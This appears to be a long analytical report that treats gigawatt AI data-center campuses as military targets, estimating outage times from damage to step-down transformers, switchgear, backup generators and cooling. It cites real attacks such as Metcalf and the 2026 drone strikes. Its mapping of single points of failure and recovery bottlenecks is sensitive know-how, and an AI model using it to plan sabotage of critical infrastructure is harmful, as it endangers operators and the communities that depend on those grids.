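# Critical components of gigawatt AI data-center campuses as military targets

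## How a gigawatt AI campus works and what it depends on

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site that together draw about 1,000 megawatts of electricity or more, mostly for chips that train and run AI models. The chips sit in racks inside chip halls. Support systems around the halls supply power and remove heat, and the chips stop if either fails. War damage could therefore shut down a campus without destroying its chips, and the length of the outage would depend on which parts were lost.

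Data centers are large, expensive and unable to move, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars note for the Modern War Institute at West Point, and Iran and Ukraine both attacked some in 2026. Strategists therefore want to know how long an attack could shut one down. The answer also matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that rival states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, because threatening an outage of a month is a much weaker deterrent than threatening an outage of several years.

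A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which a site uses energy, rather than the total it uses over a year. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

### From the transmission grid to the chip

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Less current means less heat in the wires and less need for thick copper. Grids therefore carry power over long distances at very high voltage, but a processor runs at about one volt. Most of the electrical equipment on a campus exists to lower the voltage in stages and to cut off any circuit that develops a fault.

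Power arrives at a substation, a yard of transformers and switches, where transformers lower it to a voltage the campus can distribute. It then passes through switchgear, the breakers and switches that route it and isolate faulty circuits. In the hierarchy described in *EasyRider* (2026), power then flows through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), distribution units that each serve a floor or a row, and branch circuits before reaching the rack. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) gives example voltages for the later stages. A transformer lowers 35,000 volts to 415 or 480, and converters downstream of the UPS turn alternating current into direct current and lower the voltage in steps to the one volt the processor uses.

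The UPS is only one part of the backup supply, though people often take it for the whole. It consists of a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a battery, and a second converter that turns direct current back into alternating current. The battery responds at once when the grid fails, but it carries the load for only seconds or minutes. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, describe the UPS as a bridge to other backup sources, most commonly diesel generators and in some cases gas turbines or fuel cells.

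This equipment is changing quickly. Song and colleagues point out that a rack drawing a full megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes at the conventional 48 volts, which is very hard to wire. At 800 volts the same rack needs 1,250 amperes, so designers are moving to 800-volt direct current. As a result, campuses built a few years apart will probably not be able to share all their spare parts.

### From the chip to the outside air

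A chip does no mechanical work. Apart from a trivial amount that leaves as signals, all the electricity that goes into it comes out as heat. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, build their simulation of a liquid-cooled data center on this balance. If the processors draw power P, and a fraction φ of their heat escapes into the room, then

heat into the liquid = (1 − φ) × P

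heat into the room air = φ × P + losses in the UPS

In the warm-water example, 5 percent of the computing heat goes into the room air (φ = 0.05) and the UPS is 94 percent efficient. For every megawatt of computing, the liquid removes 950 kilowatts of heat and the room air takes the other 50, plus roughly 60 more from the UPS if it stands in the same space. Even a liquid-cooled hall therefore needs some air cooling.

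The heat absorbed by the liquid leaves the building in steps. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for coolant, sits directly on the chip. The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps and heat exchangers that passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. That loop carries the heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates water, or a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, and either one releases it to the outside air. Where the water has to be colder than the weather allows, a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, cools it further. Ko and colleagues' warm-water design supplies the building loop at 45 °C and the racks at 47 °C. Water that warm can release its heat to the outside air without refrigeration in most weather, so such a site may seldom need a chiller.

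Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's measure of how much incoming power reaches the computers, is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, calculate that best practice with today's liquid cooling could reach 1.07 to 1.08. A campus drawing 1,000 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2 would deliver about 833 megawatts to its computers, and the other 167 would go to pumps, fans, chillers and electrical losses. At 1.07, the computers would get about 935. In either case, nearly all of the power becomes heat, so the campus has to remove about a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs.

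Ignoring spare capacity, the share of a campus that can compute is no larger than the smallest of four shares: the power that still arrives, the heat that the cooling can still remove, the chips that still function, and the chips that the network can still reach. If damage leaves the campus with 40 percent of its cooling, at most about 40 percent of the chips can run at full power, even if all of them are intact. Engineers would call the other 60 percent a functional loss, meaning equipment that has stopped doing its job, whether or not it has been destroyed.

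The cooling chain depends on the power chain, and mostly not the reverse. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a layout in which the same 480-volt supply feeds the cooling system, the UPS and the computers. A site that loses power therefore loses its cooling too, unless it has backup for the pumps and fans. If only the cooling fails, the site still has electricity, but its chips have to slow down or shut off before they overheat.

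### Redundancy and recovery time

Operators expect machines to break, and they describe their spare capacity in terms of N, the number of units a job requires. If a hall needs four chillers, an N design has four, an N+1 design has five, and a 2N design has two complete sets of four.

One spare unit greatly reduces the risk from ordinary breakdowns. If each chiller is out of service 1 percent of the time and breakdowns are independent, a hall that needs four chillers and has no spare is short of cooling about 3.9 percent of the time. A fifth chiller reduces that to about 0.1 percent. But a fire, a flood or an attack can disable several neighboring units together, possibly including the spare, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Redundancy figures for a data center describe how it copes with wear and accident, and are of limited use for judging how it would cope with war.

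Recovery time is the more useful measure after an attack. It is the time from the damage until a stated share of computing capacity works again. An estimate has to include that share, because a campus might have half its chips running within weeks and wait more than a year for the last tenth. Recovery time differs from lead time, which runs from the order for a piece of equipment to its delivery. A spare in a warehouse removes the lead time. Without one, the operator has to wait for the factory, then for transport, installation and testing.

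Song and colleagues report that building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Those figures describe new projects, where much of the delay comes from queues, permits and planning. A damaged campus would presumably keep its land and its right to a connection, so the figures overstate repair times, perhaps by a lot. Equipment shortages, however, affect repairs as well as new projects. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

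### Two meanings of "interconnect"

In writing about data centers, "interconnect" can mean either the link between a site and the transmission grid, as power engineers use it, or the links between chips, as computer engineers do. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) uses both senses within a page, where "high-speed interconnects" join processors and "grid-interconnection investment" pays for power lines. Here, "grid connection" refers to the link to the transmission grid, and "cluster network" refers to the switches, optical parts and fiber that let the chips on a campus work on one job.

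A campus that loses its grid connection shuts down unless it can generate its own power. If it loses its cluster network instead, the chips still have power and cooling, and small groups of them may still do useful work, but they cannot train one large model together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design in which one such network joins hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

### Size and cost

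In November 2026 the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks had about 1,037 megawatts of computing power, and the next two had about 946 and 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates leave out cooling and electrical losses. With a PUE (total power divided by computing power) of 1.2, the first site would draw about 1,240 megawatts and the second about 1,135, so both count as gigawatt campuses. The third would draw about 990, which makes it borderline. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned capacity should reach about 2,263 megawatts of computing power in 2028. Some companies are planning much larger campuses. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI had leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy.

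Van Nieuwerburgh's figures allow a rough count of the chips on a gigawatt campus. A current rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the hypothetical campus, with 833 megawatts for computing, would hold about 5,900 racks, or 420,000 chips. Ko and colleagues' example building has about 3.8 kilowatts of computing per square meter. At that density, the campus would need about 217,000 square meters (2.3 million square feet) of floor space, excluding the substation and outdoor cooling equipment. This figure is extrapolated from a mid-sized building and could easily be off by half. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so by this estimate the campus would have the floor space of more than twenty average data centers.

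Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. The breakdown comes from a 200-megawatt campus, and multiplying it by five gives the larger one:

| | 200 MW campus | Scaled to 1 GW | Share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Data-center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Added power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |

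The chip racks alone, at about $4 million each, account for more than half of the total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of capital spending, and that its prices vary little from country to country.

A part's cost is a poor guide to how much depends on it. The added power infrastructure accounts for a twentieth of the total cost, but the rest of the campus cannot run without power. An owner with $28 billion of intact computing equipment therefore has every reason to pay well over the usual price for a transformer that gets it running again, though paying more does not always shorten the wait.

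A campus that is shut down still costs its owner money. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing power at $8.5 billion, with the purchase price of equipment spread over its useful life. Under the model's assumptions about prices and use, electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. Most of the rest continues whether or not the chips run, so an idle campus would cost its owner something like $20 million a day, not counting lost revenue. The yearly total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment becomes obsolete after three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

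No gigawatt campus has yet been attacked in war. The data centers that Iranian drones hit in the Gulf in March 2026 and Ukrainian drones hit in Russia in October mainly served ordinary cloud customers, although some of the Russian ones also housed AI supercomputers. *Data Centers* (Livio, Gattie and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical need of a traditional data center at 5 to 10 megawatts, while Vogt and Kollars put it at 20 or more. Cloud companies' sites are larger, but even a 50-megawatt site is a twentieth the size of a gigawatt campus, and a utility can supply it with smaller, more common equipment. The 2026 strikes are therefore good evidence of how strikes damage buildings, servers and cooling equipment, but weaker evidence of how long a gigawatt campus would take to restore.

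### How training sites differ from cloud sites

The racks are the most visible difference. Van Nieuwerburgh puts traditional racks at 5 to 10 kilowatts and current AI racks well above 100. Part of the reason is that thousands of chips constantly exchange results during training, so designers pack them as tightly as they can to shorten the cables and reduce waiting. A cloud site can cool most of its servers with fans and chilled air, but air cannot carry away this much heat from so small a space, so a training site depends on pumps and pipes that reach every rack.

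The two kinds of site also differ in backup power. An ordinary data center has batteries and generators because its customers expect banking and email to work during a blackout. Microsoft describes a design that omits on-site generators, uninterruptible power supplies and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips because, it says, the local grid is already very reliable. Its target is 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the usual cost of 99.9 percent, which would allow nearly nine hours. Other operators still buy full backup.

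An operator can make that choice because a training run can stop and restart. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which work can resume, so an outage loses the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time to reload. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that, per unit of electricity, interruptible work such as the main phase of training is worth less than a tenth as much as on-demand services with guaranteed performance. An operator therefore loses relatively little by pausing training for an afternoon. But few large campuses only do training. Many run several kinds of work side by side, and answering users' requests is much harder to interrupt.

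A campus that can tolerate short interruptions cannot necessarily tolerate long ones. A checkpoint preserves the work, but resuming it elsewhere requires hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, and few other sites have that many idle. Competitors also keep expanding during the outage. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record more than triples in a year, so a campus that held the record when it shut down would have less than a third of the new leader's capacity when it reopened twelve months later, even if all its chips were intact.

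## Substations and step-down transformers

A gigawatt campus gets all its grid power through a few step-down transformers at its substation. New transformers of that size usually take two years or more to arrive, and the longest estimates of a campus outage are based on that wait. But the wait only matters if the damaged transformers are beyond repair and nothing else can take their place. Restoring most of the supply after past substation failures has sometimes taken an evening and sometimes more than a year.

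### How a transformer works

A transformer consists mainly of two coils of insulated copper wire, the windings, around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second. The changing magnetism induces a voltage in the second winding, and the ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns of wire:

V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

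A transformer that steps 345,000 volts down to 34,500 needs ten times as many turns in its first winding as in its second. It loses almost no power, so the current rises tenfold.

The core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetizes easily in one direction. Ordinary steel would waste far more energy as heat. The core and windings stand in a tank of oil, which insulates them and carries heat to outside radiators, often helped by pumps and fans. Bushings, which are conductors inside thick insulating sleeves, carry the current through the tank wall. Large transformers are very efficient, but one that handles 300 megawatts and loses half a percent must still shed 1.5 megawatts of heat.

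### Why the voltage comes down in stages

Grids carry power as three alternating currents on three sets of wires. If the voltage and current rise and fall exactly together (engineers call this unity power factor), the current in each wire is

I = P / (√3 · V)

where P is the total power and V the voltage between any two of the wires. The heat lost in a given wire grows with the square of the current. For a campus drawing 1,000 megawatts, the formula gives:

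| Voltage | Current | Heat in the same wire, compared with 345,000 volts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 345,000 volts | 1,670 amperes | 1 |
| 35,000 volts | 16,500 amperes | 97 times |
| 480 volts | 1.2 million amperes | about 517,000 times |

Designers carry power across the campus at an intermediate voltage, such as 35,000 volts, and lower it again beside each hall. Carrying it at 480 volts would mean moving 1.2 million amperes across the campus, which is impractical. Bringing 345,000 volts right up to the halls is also impractical, because equipment at that voltage is very large and needs meters of clear space around it. A small transformer beside a hall, supplying 2.5 megawatts at 480 volts, delivers about 3,000 amperes, which heavy copper bars can carry over a short distance.

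A campus needs two classes of transformer, both rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts at unity power factor. A hypothetical gigawatt campus might have four 300 MVA units at the grid connection and about 400 units of 2.5 MVA beside the halls. If a small unit fails and has no backup, the campus loses 0.25% of its capacity. If one large unit fails, the other three can carry 900 megawatts. If two fail, the remaining two can carry 600.

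The large units can operate at very high voltages. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) describes orders for new AI data centers in the United States: $163 million for 765,000-volt transformers and $124 million for 345,000-volt ones. The small units are distribution transformers, the kind utilities install near homes, shops and factories. Many are pad-mounted, which means they sit in a locked steel cabinet on a concrete base.

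Switchgear connects and protects all of these. When a breaker opens under load, current keeps flowing between its contacts as an arc, which the breaker has to extinguish within a few hundredths of a second. Relays measure the current and voltage on each circuit and trip the breakers around a fault so that the rest of the substation can keep running. Without working breakers and relays, an operator cannot safely connect even an undamaged transformer.

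### Why the large units are hard to replace

Large transformers are usually built to order. Each has to match the voltages on both sides, the currents that a fault could produce at that point in the grid, and the space and foundations at the site. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), estimates that factories make only about 1.3 large transformers per design. An idle unit at one substation may therefore be unsuitable for another.

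The size of large transformers further delays their replacement. Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) compares the largest transformers to a two-story house in size and a fully loaded Boeing 747 in weight. Few railcars can carry them, and Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* cites the Department of Energy's view that logistics alone can add months to a replacement.

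The small transformers are easier to move and more standardized than the large ones, but Pereira still counts more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformer in the United States. If a campus bought 400 identical ones, any of them could replace any other, and a crew could move one from a less important building.

### Lead times and prices

Before the pandemic, buyers waited 7 to 14 months for a large transformer, according to Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one American factory quoted five, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024) by NIAC, a panel of government advisers. *Making the connection* (2025), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives the best averages for 2025, which were 138 weeks in the first quarter and 128 in the second.

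Lead-time estimates for 2026 vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) cites PwC analysts' estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units. The figures differ partly because "up to four years" describes the worst cases, while an average includes many units much smaller than a gigawatt campus would need. Wood Mackenzie groups its lead times by transformer type, not voltage, so its 128-week figure probably understates the wait for a 345,000-volt unit. For a campus, two to three years is a reasonable central estimate, and four is possible.

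The table compares the classes of equipment. Its figures come from Wood Mackenzie, except for the price rise for power transformers, which Power Magazine reports, and the lead time for high-voltage breakers, which the Cobb County Courier takes from a Duke University study.

| Equipment | Place on a campus | Average lead time | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power transformers | Grid connection | 128 weeks (mid-2025) | Up 77% since 2019 |
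| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | Beside the halls | 46 weeks (mid-2025) | Up 20% since January 2023 |
| Switchgear | Substation and halls | 44 weeks (mid-2025) | Since January 2021, high-voltage up 35%, medium-voltage up 50% |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Substation | 151 weeks (late 2023) | Breakers of all voltages up 47% since January 2021 |

Circuit breakers are easy to overlook, but in late 2023 they had longer lead times than transformers did in 2025, so an operator who found a spare transformer could still have waited years for the breakers needed to connect it. The breaker figure is now old, and the market has changed since. The lead time for pad-mounted transformers rose from 30 weeks in the first quarter of 2025 to 46 weeks in the second.

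Some of the reported price rises are general inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* finds that inflation-adjusted prices of both large and small transformers rose about 40 percent from 2020 to 2024, roughly consistent with the 77 percent rise reported by Power Magazine over a somewhat longer period.

A 211 MVA unit for a power plant cost $1.9 million in 2019 and almost $3 million in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*, a web article with the same title as the study. At the same price per MVA, the hypothetical campus's four 300 MVA units would cost about $17 million. Units for the highest voltages cost much more, but an idle campus costs roughly $20 million a day, so the owner would recover even several times the $17 million within weeks. Leaving the whole campus idle for the full 128-week wait would cost about $18 billion.

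An owner facing that bill would try to get a transformer ahead of other buyers. Yury Dvorkin, who studies power systems at Johns Hopkins University, expects transformers to go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium" (Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). A government that considered the campus vital could also move its order ahead of others. Published lead times therefore overstate the wait for a rich owner with political support, but only if a transformer already being built for someone else fits the campus. Often it won't, because manufacturers build an average of only 1.3 units per design.

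### What slows production

Electrical steel gets the most attention. Only one mill in the United States makes the grain-oriented kind, according to Tuddenham, but manufacturers can import finished cores instead. Wood Mackenzie shows that they have done so from Canada and Mexico since the steel tariffs of 2018, which did not cover cores. In its example, a 20 MVA transformer costs $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core. The steel is therefore a moderate constraint unless a country is cut off from its neighbors, when it becomes a serious one.

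The windings need copper wire made to exact specifications, which Wood Mackenzie also lists as a bottleneck. Workers wind and insulate much of a large unit by hand, a skill that takes years to learn well. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, reports that manufacturers consider the shortage of skilled workers one of the biggest obstacles to expansion. Design engineers are scarce because almost every order needs its own drawings, which is also why transformers take so long to produce.

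Each finished transformer must then pass tests at and above its working voltage before it leaves the factory. These tests require a test bay, a large shielded hall with its own high-voltage supply, and a factory cannot ship transformers faster than its bays can test them. Even with more money, a factory cannot quickly add this equipment. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), an executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy puts the lead time for specialized factory equipment at two to four years. If a factory decided to expand on the day of an attack, the damaged campus would probably receive its transformers from an existing line before the expansion delivered any.

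Manufacturers began expanding some time ago, however, and new capacity is on its way. Rystad Energy expects factories able to make nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformers a year to open in 2026, with the United States in the lead. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that buyers are turning to Turkey, China, South Korea and India, and that some prices and lead times may already have peaked. Some of the new capacity is for units smaller than a gigawatt campus would normally use. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) describes a plant for units of 10 to 160 MVA at up to 230,000 volts. A campus could run on seven of the largest if its local grid could supply a gigawatt at that voltage, and they might be easier to replace than four bigger ones.

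Forecasters disagree about whether the American shortage of power transformers will ease. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortfall to shrink from 30 percent in 2025 to 5 percent in 2030, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect shortages to begin in 2027 and become acute by 2030, with data centers responsible for as much as two-thirds of the gap. Their forecast differs partly because they also count raw materials, beginning with copper. Tuddenham reports that the country will be almost 15 percent short of transformers if demand stays high but will have enough if demand grows modestly.

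For a campus damaged in war, the more relevant case is one in which trade also breaks down. When the researchers modeled a drop of up to 70 percent in materials from unstable trading partners, the transformer shortfall widened to about 25 percent. That scenario doesn't include a loss of imported finished transformers, and RMI estimates that American factories met only a fifth of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025. A war that put data centers at risk could easily interrupt shipping too, which would make the peacetime averages too optimistic. In April 2026 the Trump administration called domestic capacity "dangerously limited" and invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance factories and buy their output. RMI notes that funding will depend partly on Congress.

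### Repair or replacement

After a transformer fails, engineers first test what still works. They measure the resistance of the windings and insulation, check the voltage ratio, and analyze the gases dissolved in the oil, because oil and paper release characteristic gases when they overheat. If the core and windings are sound, a crew can often repair the transformer on site by replacing bushings, radiators, pumps or control wiring and supplying clean oil. Serious damage to the windings or core usually requires factory repair or a new transformer.

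*Severe Flooding Damages Transformer Substations* (2015), a bulletin from NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a substation outage caused by damage to control equipment. A flood ruined monitoring and control equipment in the basements of two substations, cutting off about 3,800 megawatts, nearly as much as four gigawatt campuses would draw. Utilities needed several days to restore it all. The loss was functional and had a common cause at both substations, but no transformers had to be replaced.

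Repairs to a substation's conductors can go faster still. When a substation failure in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers one Saturday afternoon, crews had restored it to about 70 percent of them by 9:30 that evening. The electricians' union account, IBEW 1245's *How experience and skill guided 1245 members* (2026), describes how one technician worked on the damaged bus, the set of heavy conductors that links the circuits in a substation. The union has an interest in praising its members, but the timing is easy to check. The utility was helped by having experienced people nearby, and a remote campus might wait longer for the same crew.

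Replacing large transformers can take a year or more. A fire at the Westwing substation in Arizona in 2004 damaged or destroyed five of its 14 transformers. The utility switched on three new ones one year and two days later, according to The Electricity Forum's *Arizona Public Service powers up new transformers one year after fire*, and in the meantime had to ask customers to save power during the hottest months. At the time, a large transformer normally took about a year to arrive. Replacing the same number today could easily take twice as long, unless the owner could draw on a pool of spares.

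Delivery is not the end of the work. Manufacturers usually ship a large transformer without its oil, bushings and radiators to save weight, and fill the tank with dry gas to keep moisture out. Before it arrives, a crew has to remove the old unit and check or rebuild the foundation. Then the work goes roughly like this:

1. Riggers slide the tank onto its foundation, and engineers check whether the journey shifted anything inside.
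2. A crew attaches the bushings, radiators, fans and pumps.
3. Pumps hold the tank under vacuum to draw moisture out of the paper insulation, and then fill it with dried oil.
4. Engineers repeat many of the electrical tests and compare the results with those from the factory.
5. Technicians set the relays for the new machine and test that they trip the right breakers.
6. The operator energizes the transformer without a load, watches it for a day or so, and then adds load in steps.

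All this typically takes weeks, and rushing the drying risks ruining a transformer that took two years to arrive. Other work at the site can add more time. In 2022 a transformer failed at a substation in Eugene, Oregon. The American Public Power Association reports that the station's return date was affected both by supply shortages and by the utility's decision to build earthquake-resistant foundations and modernize the controls during the outage. After the new transformer was in place and the controls had passed their tests, the crew still had to test the outgoing cables.

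### The repairs at Metcalf

The best-known case of deliberate damage to an American substation is the April 2013 attack on Metcalf, near San Jose, California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (February 2014) lists 13 damaged transformers and four damaged circuit breakers. A later version of the briefing, Fugere (2014), *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, lists 17 transformers, the number most accounts repeat. It may count the four breakers as transformers.

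Restoring Metcalf cost $15.4 million and took about four weeks. The cost was around $900,000 per damaged item, less than half of Wood Mackenzie's figure for the 2019 price of a single 211 MVA transformer. No manufacturer could have designed and built 13 large transformers in four weeks, then or now, so crews must have repaired most of them in place. Metcalf therefore shows that a substation can lose many transformers at once and still recover within weeks if crews can repair the damage. It does not show how long recovery would have taken if the windings had burned.

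The commission recorded no outages, although some accounts mention brief interruptions nearby. Customers kept their supply because the network around Metcalf was dense enough for grid operators to send power around the substation on other lines. Operators also asked power plants in Silicon Valley to generate more, and demand was relatively low because the attack came on an April night. On a hot afternoon, the same damage might have caused a blackout.

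### Whether a campus could be rerouted

Metcalf was a junction, and its customers had other paths to the grid. A gigawatt campus with one dedicated substation could not count on rerouted power. Grid operators might bring a gigawatt to the campus by another route, but it would arrive at hundreds of thousands of volts, and the only transformers able to lower the voltage would be out of service. A second transmission line to the same substation protects the campus against the loss of a line, but not against the loss of the transformers.

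The alternative is to lower the voltage at another substation and bring the power to the campus at 35,000 volts. In Eugene, the utility supplied about 3,000 customers through neighboring substations until it had a new transformer. If most of those customers were households, they used perhaps 4 megawatts on average, so a gigawatt campus would need about 250 times as much. At 35,000 volts, a circuit carrying 500 amperes delivers about 30 megawatts, so the campus would need about 33 circuits. Few places have that many to spare, and burying new ones would take months.

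The neighboring substations would also need a gigawatt of unused transformer capacity, and the grid behind them a gigawatt of unused generation. Both are becoming scarcer. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years. Even a dense city grid has limits, which became clear when the flood disabled two substations together.

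A partial supply is much more realistic. Ten circuits from a neighboring substation would supply about 300 megawatts, enough to run close to a third of the campus. Repairing one of the four large transformers would provide about as much. The owner would then restore the campus in steps, perhaps with a third of the chips running after some weeks and the last of them off until a new transformer arrived from the factory.

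If a campus has two or more substations far enough apart that one event would not disable them all, rerouting can work more as it did at Metcalf. Operators can bring in high-voltage power through a surviving substation and distribute it over circuits between the buildings. The amount they can reroute is limited by that substation's spare transformer capacity, which the owner must buy years in advance. Large operators do not always have a second path, as a substation outage that stopped a Yandex data center in Russia in 2025 shows. An owner without one can still keep part of the campus running by generating power on site.

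## Batteries, backup generators and on-site power plants

Generators can feed power into a campus downstream of its large step-down transformers, so they could keep it running while those transformers are out of service. But owners usually buy backup for grid faults that last minutes or hours, and replacing a transformer can take two years or more. Whether generators could run the campus that long depends mostly on fuel and on whether the switchgear between them and the chips still works.

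### From grid failure to generator power

In a standard UPS, all the power passes through the converters, so the battery can take over without a break when the grid fails. Some operators save energy by running the UPS in eco mode, which sends grid power around the converters. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), an eco-mode unit picks up the load within a few milliseconds of detecting a disturbance. Computers can keep running through that gap on the energy stored in their power supplies.

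The batteries may be in central units of 2 to 5 megawatts or in smaller units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

If the grid does not return within a few seconds, the control system starts the backup generators. A diesel engine typically reaches full speed in 10 to 15 seconds. Gas engines are slower, and Rolls-Royce's *Powering data centres through the energy transition* gives 120 seconds to full load for existing models and 45 seconds for a newer one. In-rack batteries last only tens of seconds, so a site that pairs them with gas engines needs more storage to carry the load until the engines can take over.

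Generators that feed the same circuit have to turn in step. Before a breaker connects a second machine to the first, the controls match its voltage and frequency to the first machine's and wait until the peaks of the two voltages coincide. If one machine runs at 60 hertz and the other at 60.1, the peaks coincide once every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment would drive a very large current through both machines and could wreck them. Once enough generators are running together, the switchgear adds the load in blocks, because an engine that takes on too much at once slows down or stalls.

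| Stage | Typical duration |
| --- | --- |
| UPS takes over | Milliseconds |
| Battery carries the computers | Tens of seconds in the rack, a few minutes in a central UPS |
| Generators start and synchronize | About 10 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Load moves to the generators | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Generators run on stored fuel | One to three days |
| Load returns to the grid | Minutes if automatic, often hours if manual |

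The figures for stored fuel and central batteries come from Power Magazine, which adds that some batteries can last a couple of hours.

The battery backup (UPS) does not necessarily power the cooling. In a simulation in *Real-time EMT Modeling and Control Coordination of AI Data Centers* (2026), the UPS kept the computers running through a long voltage sag, but the auxiliary equipment shut off until the voltage recovered. When the researchers repeated the test with a generator already running on site, nothing shut off. Operators who want continuous cooling without a running generator have to give the pumps and fans their own battery supply.

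Data centers switch to backup fairly often, and sometimes many do it together. In July 2026, a line fault in Virginia led data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect and move to their own generators, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. PJM considers this a problem because a sudden drop in demand disturbs the voltage and frequency for everyone else. After a similar event in 2024, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, mostly because the sites' controls had counted repeated disturbances and would not reconnect until staff switched them back. These events show that the early stages of the sequence work at large scale, but none lasted long enough to test the fuel supply, so they provide little evidence about the later stages.

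### How much fuel a campus burns

Suppose a block of a campus draws 100 megawatts, including its cooling, and its diesel generators burn 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for large engines near full load. Then

fuel per day = 100,000 kW × 24 h × 0.27 L/kWh = 648,000 liters

A road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, so the block needs 22 deliveries a day.

| Running time | 100 MW block | Tankers | 1,000 MW campus | Tankers |
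| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.65 million liters | 22 | 6.5 million liters | 216 |
| 3 days | 1.9 million liters | 65 | 19 million liters | 648 |
| 30 days | 19 million liters | 648 | 194 million liters | 6,480 |

A gigawatt campus running entirely on diesel generators would burn about 41,000 barrels a day, around 1 percent of all the diesel and similar fuel that the United States uses. It would need a tanker delivery every seven minutes, day and night.

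At an assumed $1 a liter, diesel would cost $6.5 million a day, about four times as much as grid electricity. But the campus's other costs are roughly $20 million a day whether or not its chips run, so an owner would probably pay for the diesel if deliveries continued.

Data centers might not get enough diesel for their backup generators in an emergency that affects a whole region. *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the Spanish blackout of 2025 because suppliers had more orders than they could fill. Hospitals, telephone networks and water companies need the same fuel, as do armies in a war. Some governments now classify data centers as critical infrastructure, which in some places helps them get priority for fuel.

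### Why some AI sites back up only part of their load

Diesel backup also requires many engines. HeavyQuip Magazine's *AI's Power Hunger Is Opening a New Diesel Market Beyond the Jobsite* (2026) describes a site where 101 generators provide 313 megawatts, or 3.1 megawatts each. A gigawatt would take 323 engines of that size, without spares. If the operator tested each one monthly, that would be about eleven tests a day.

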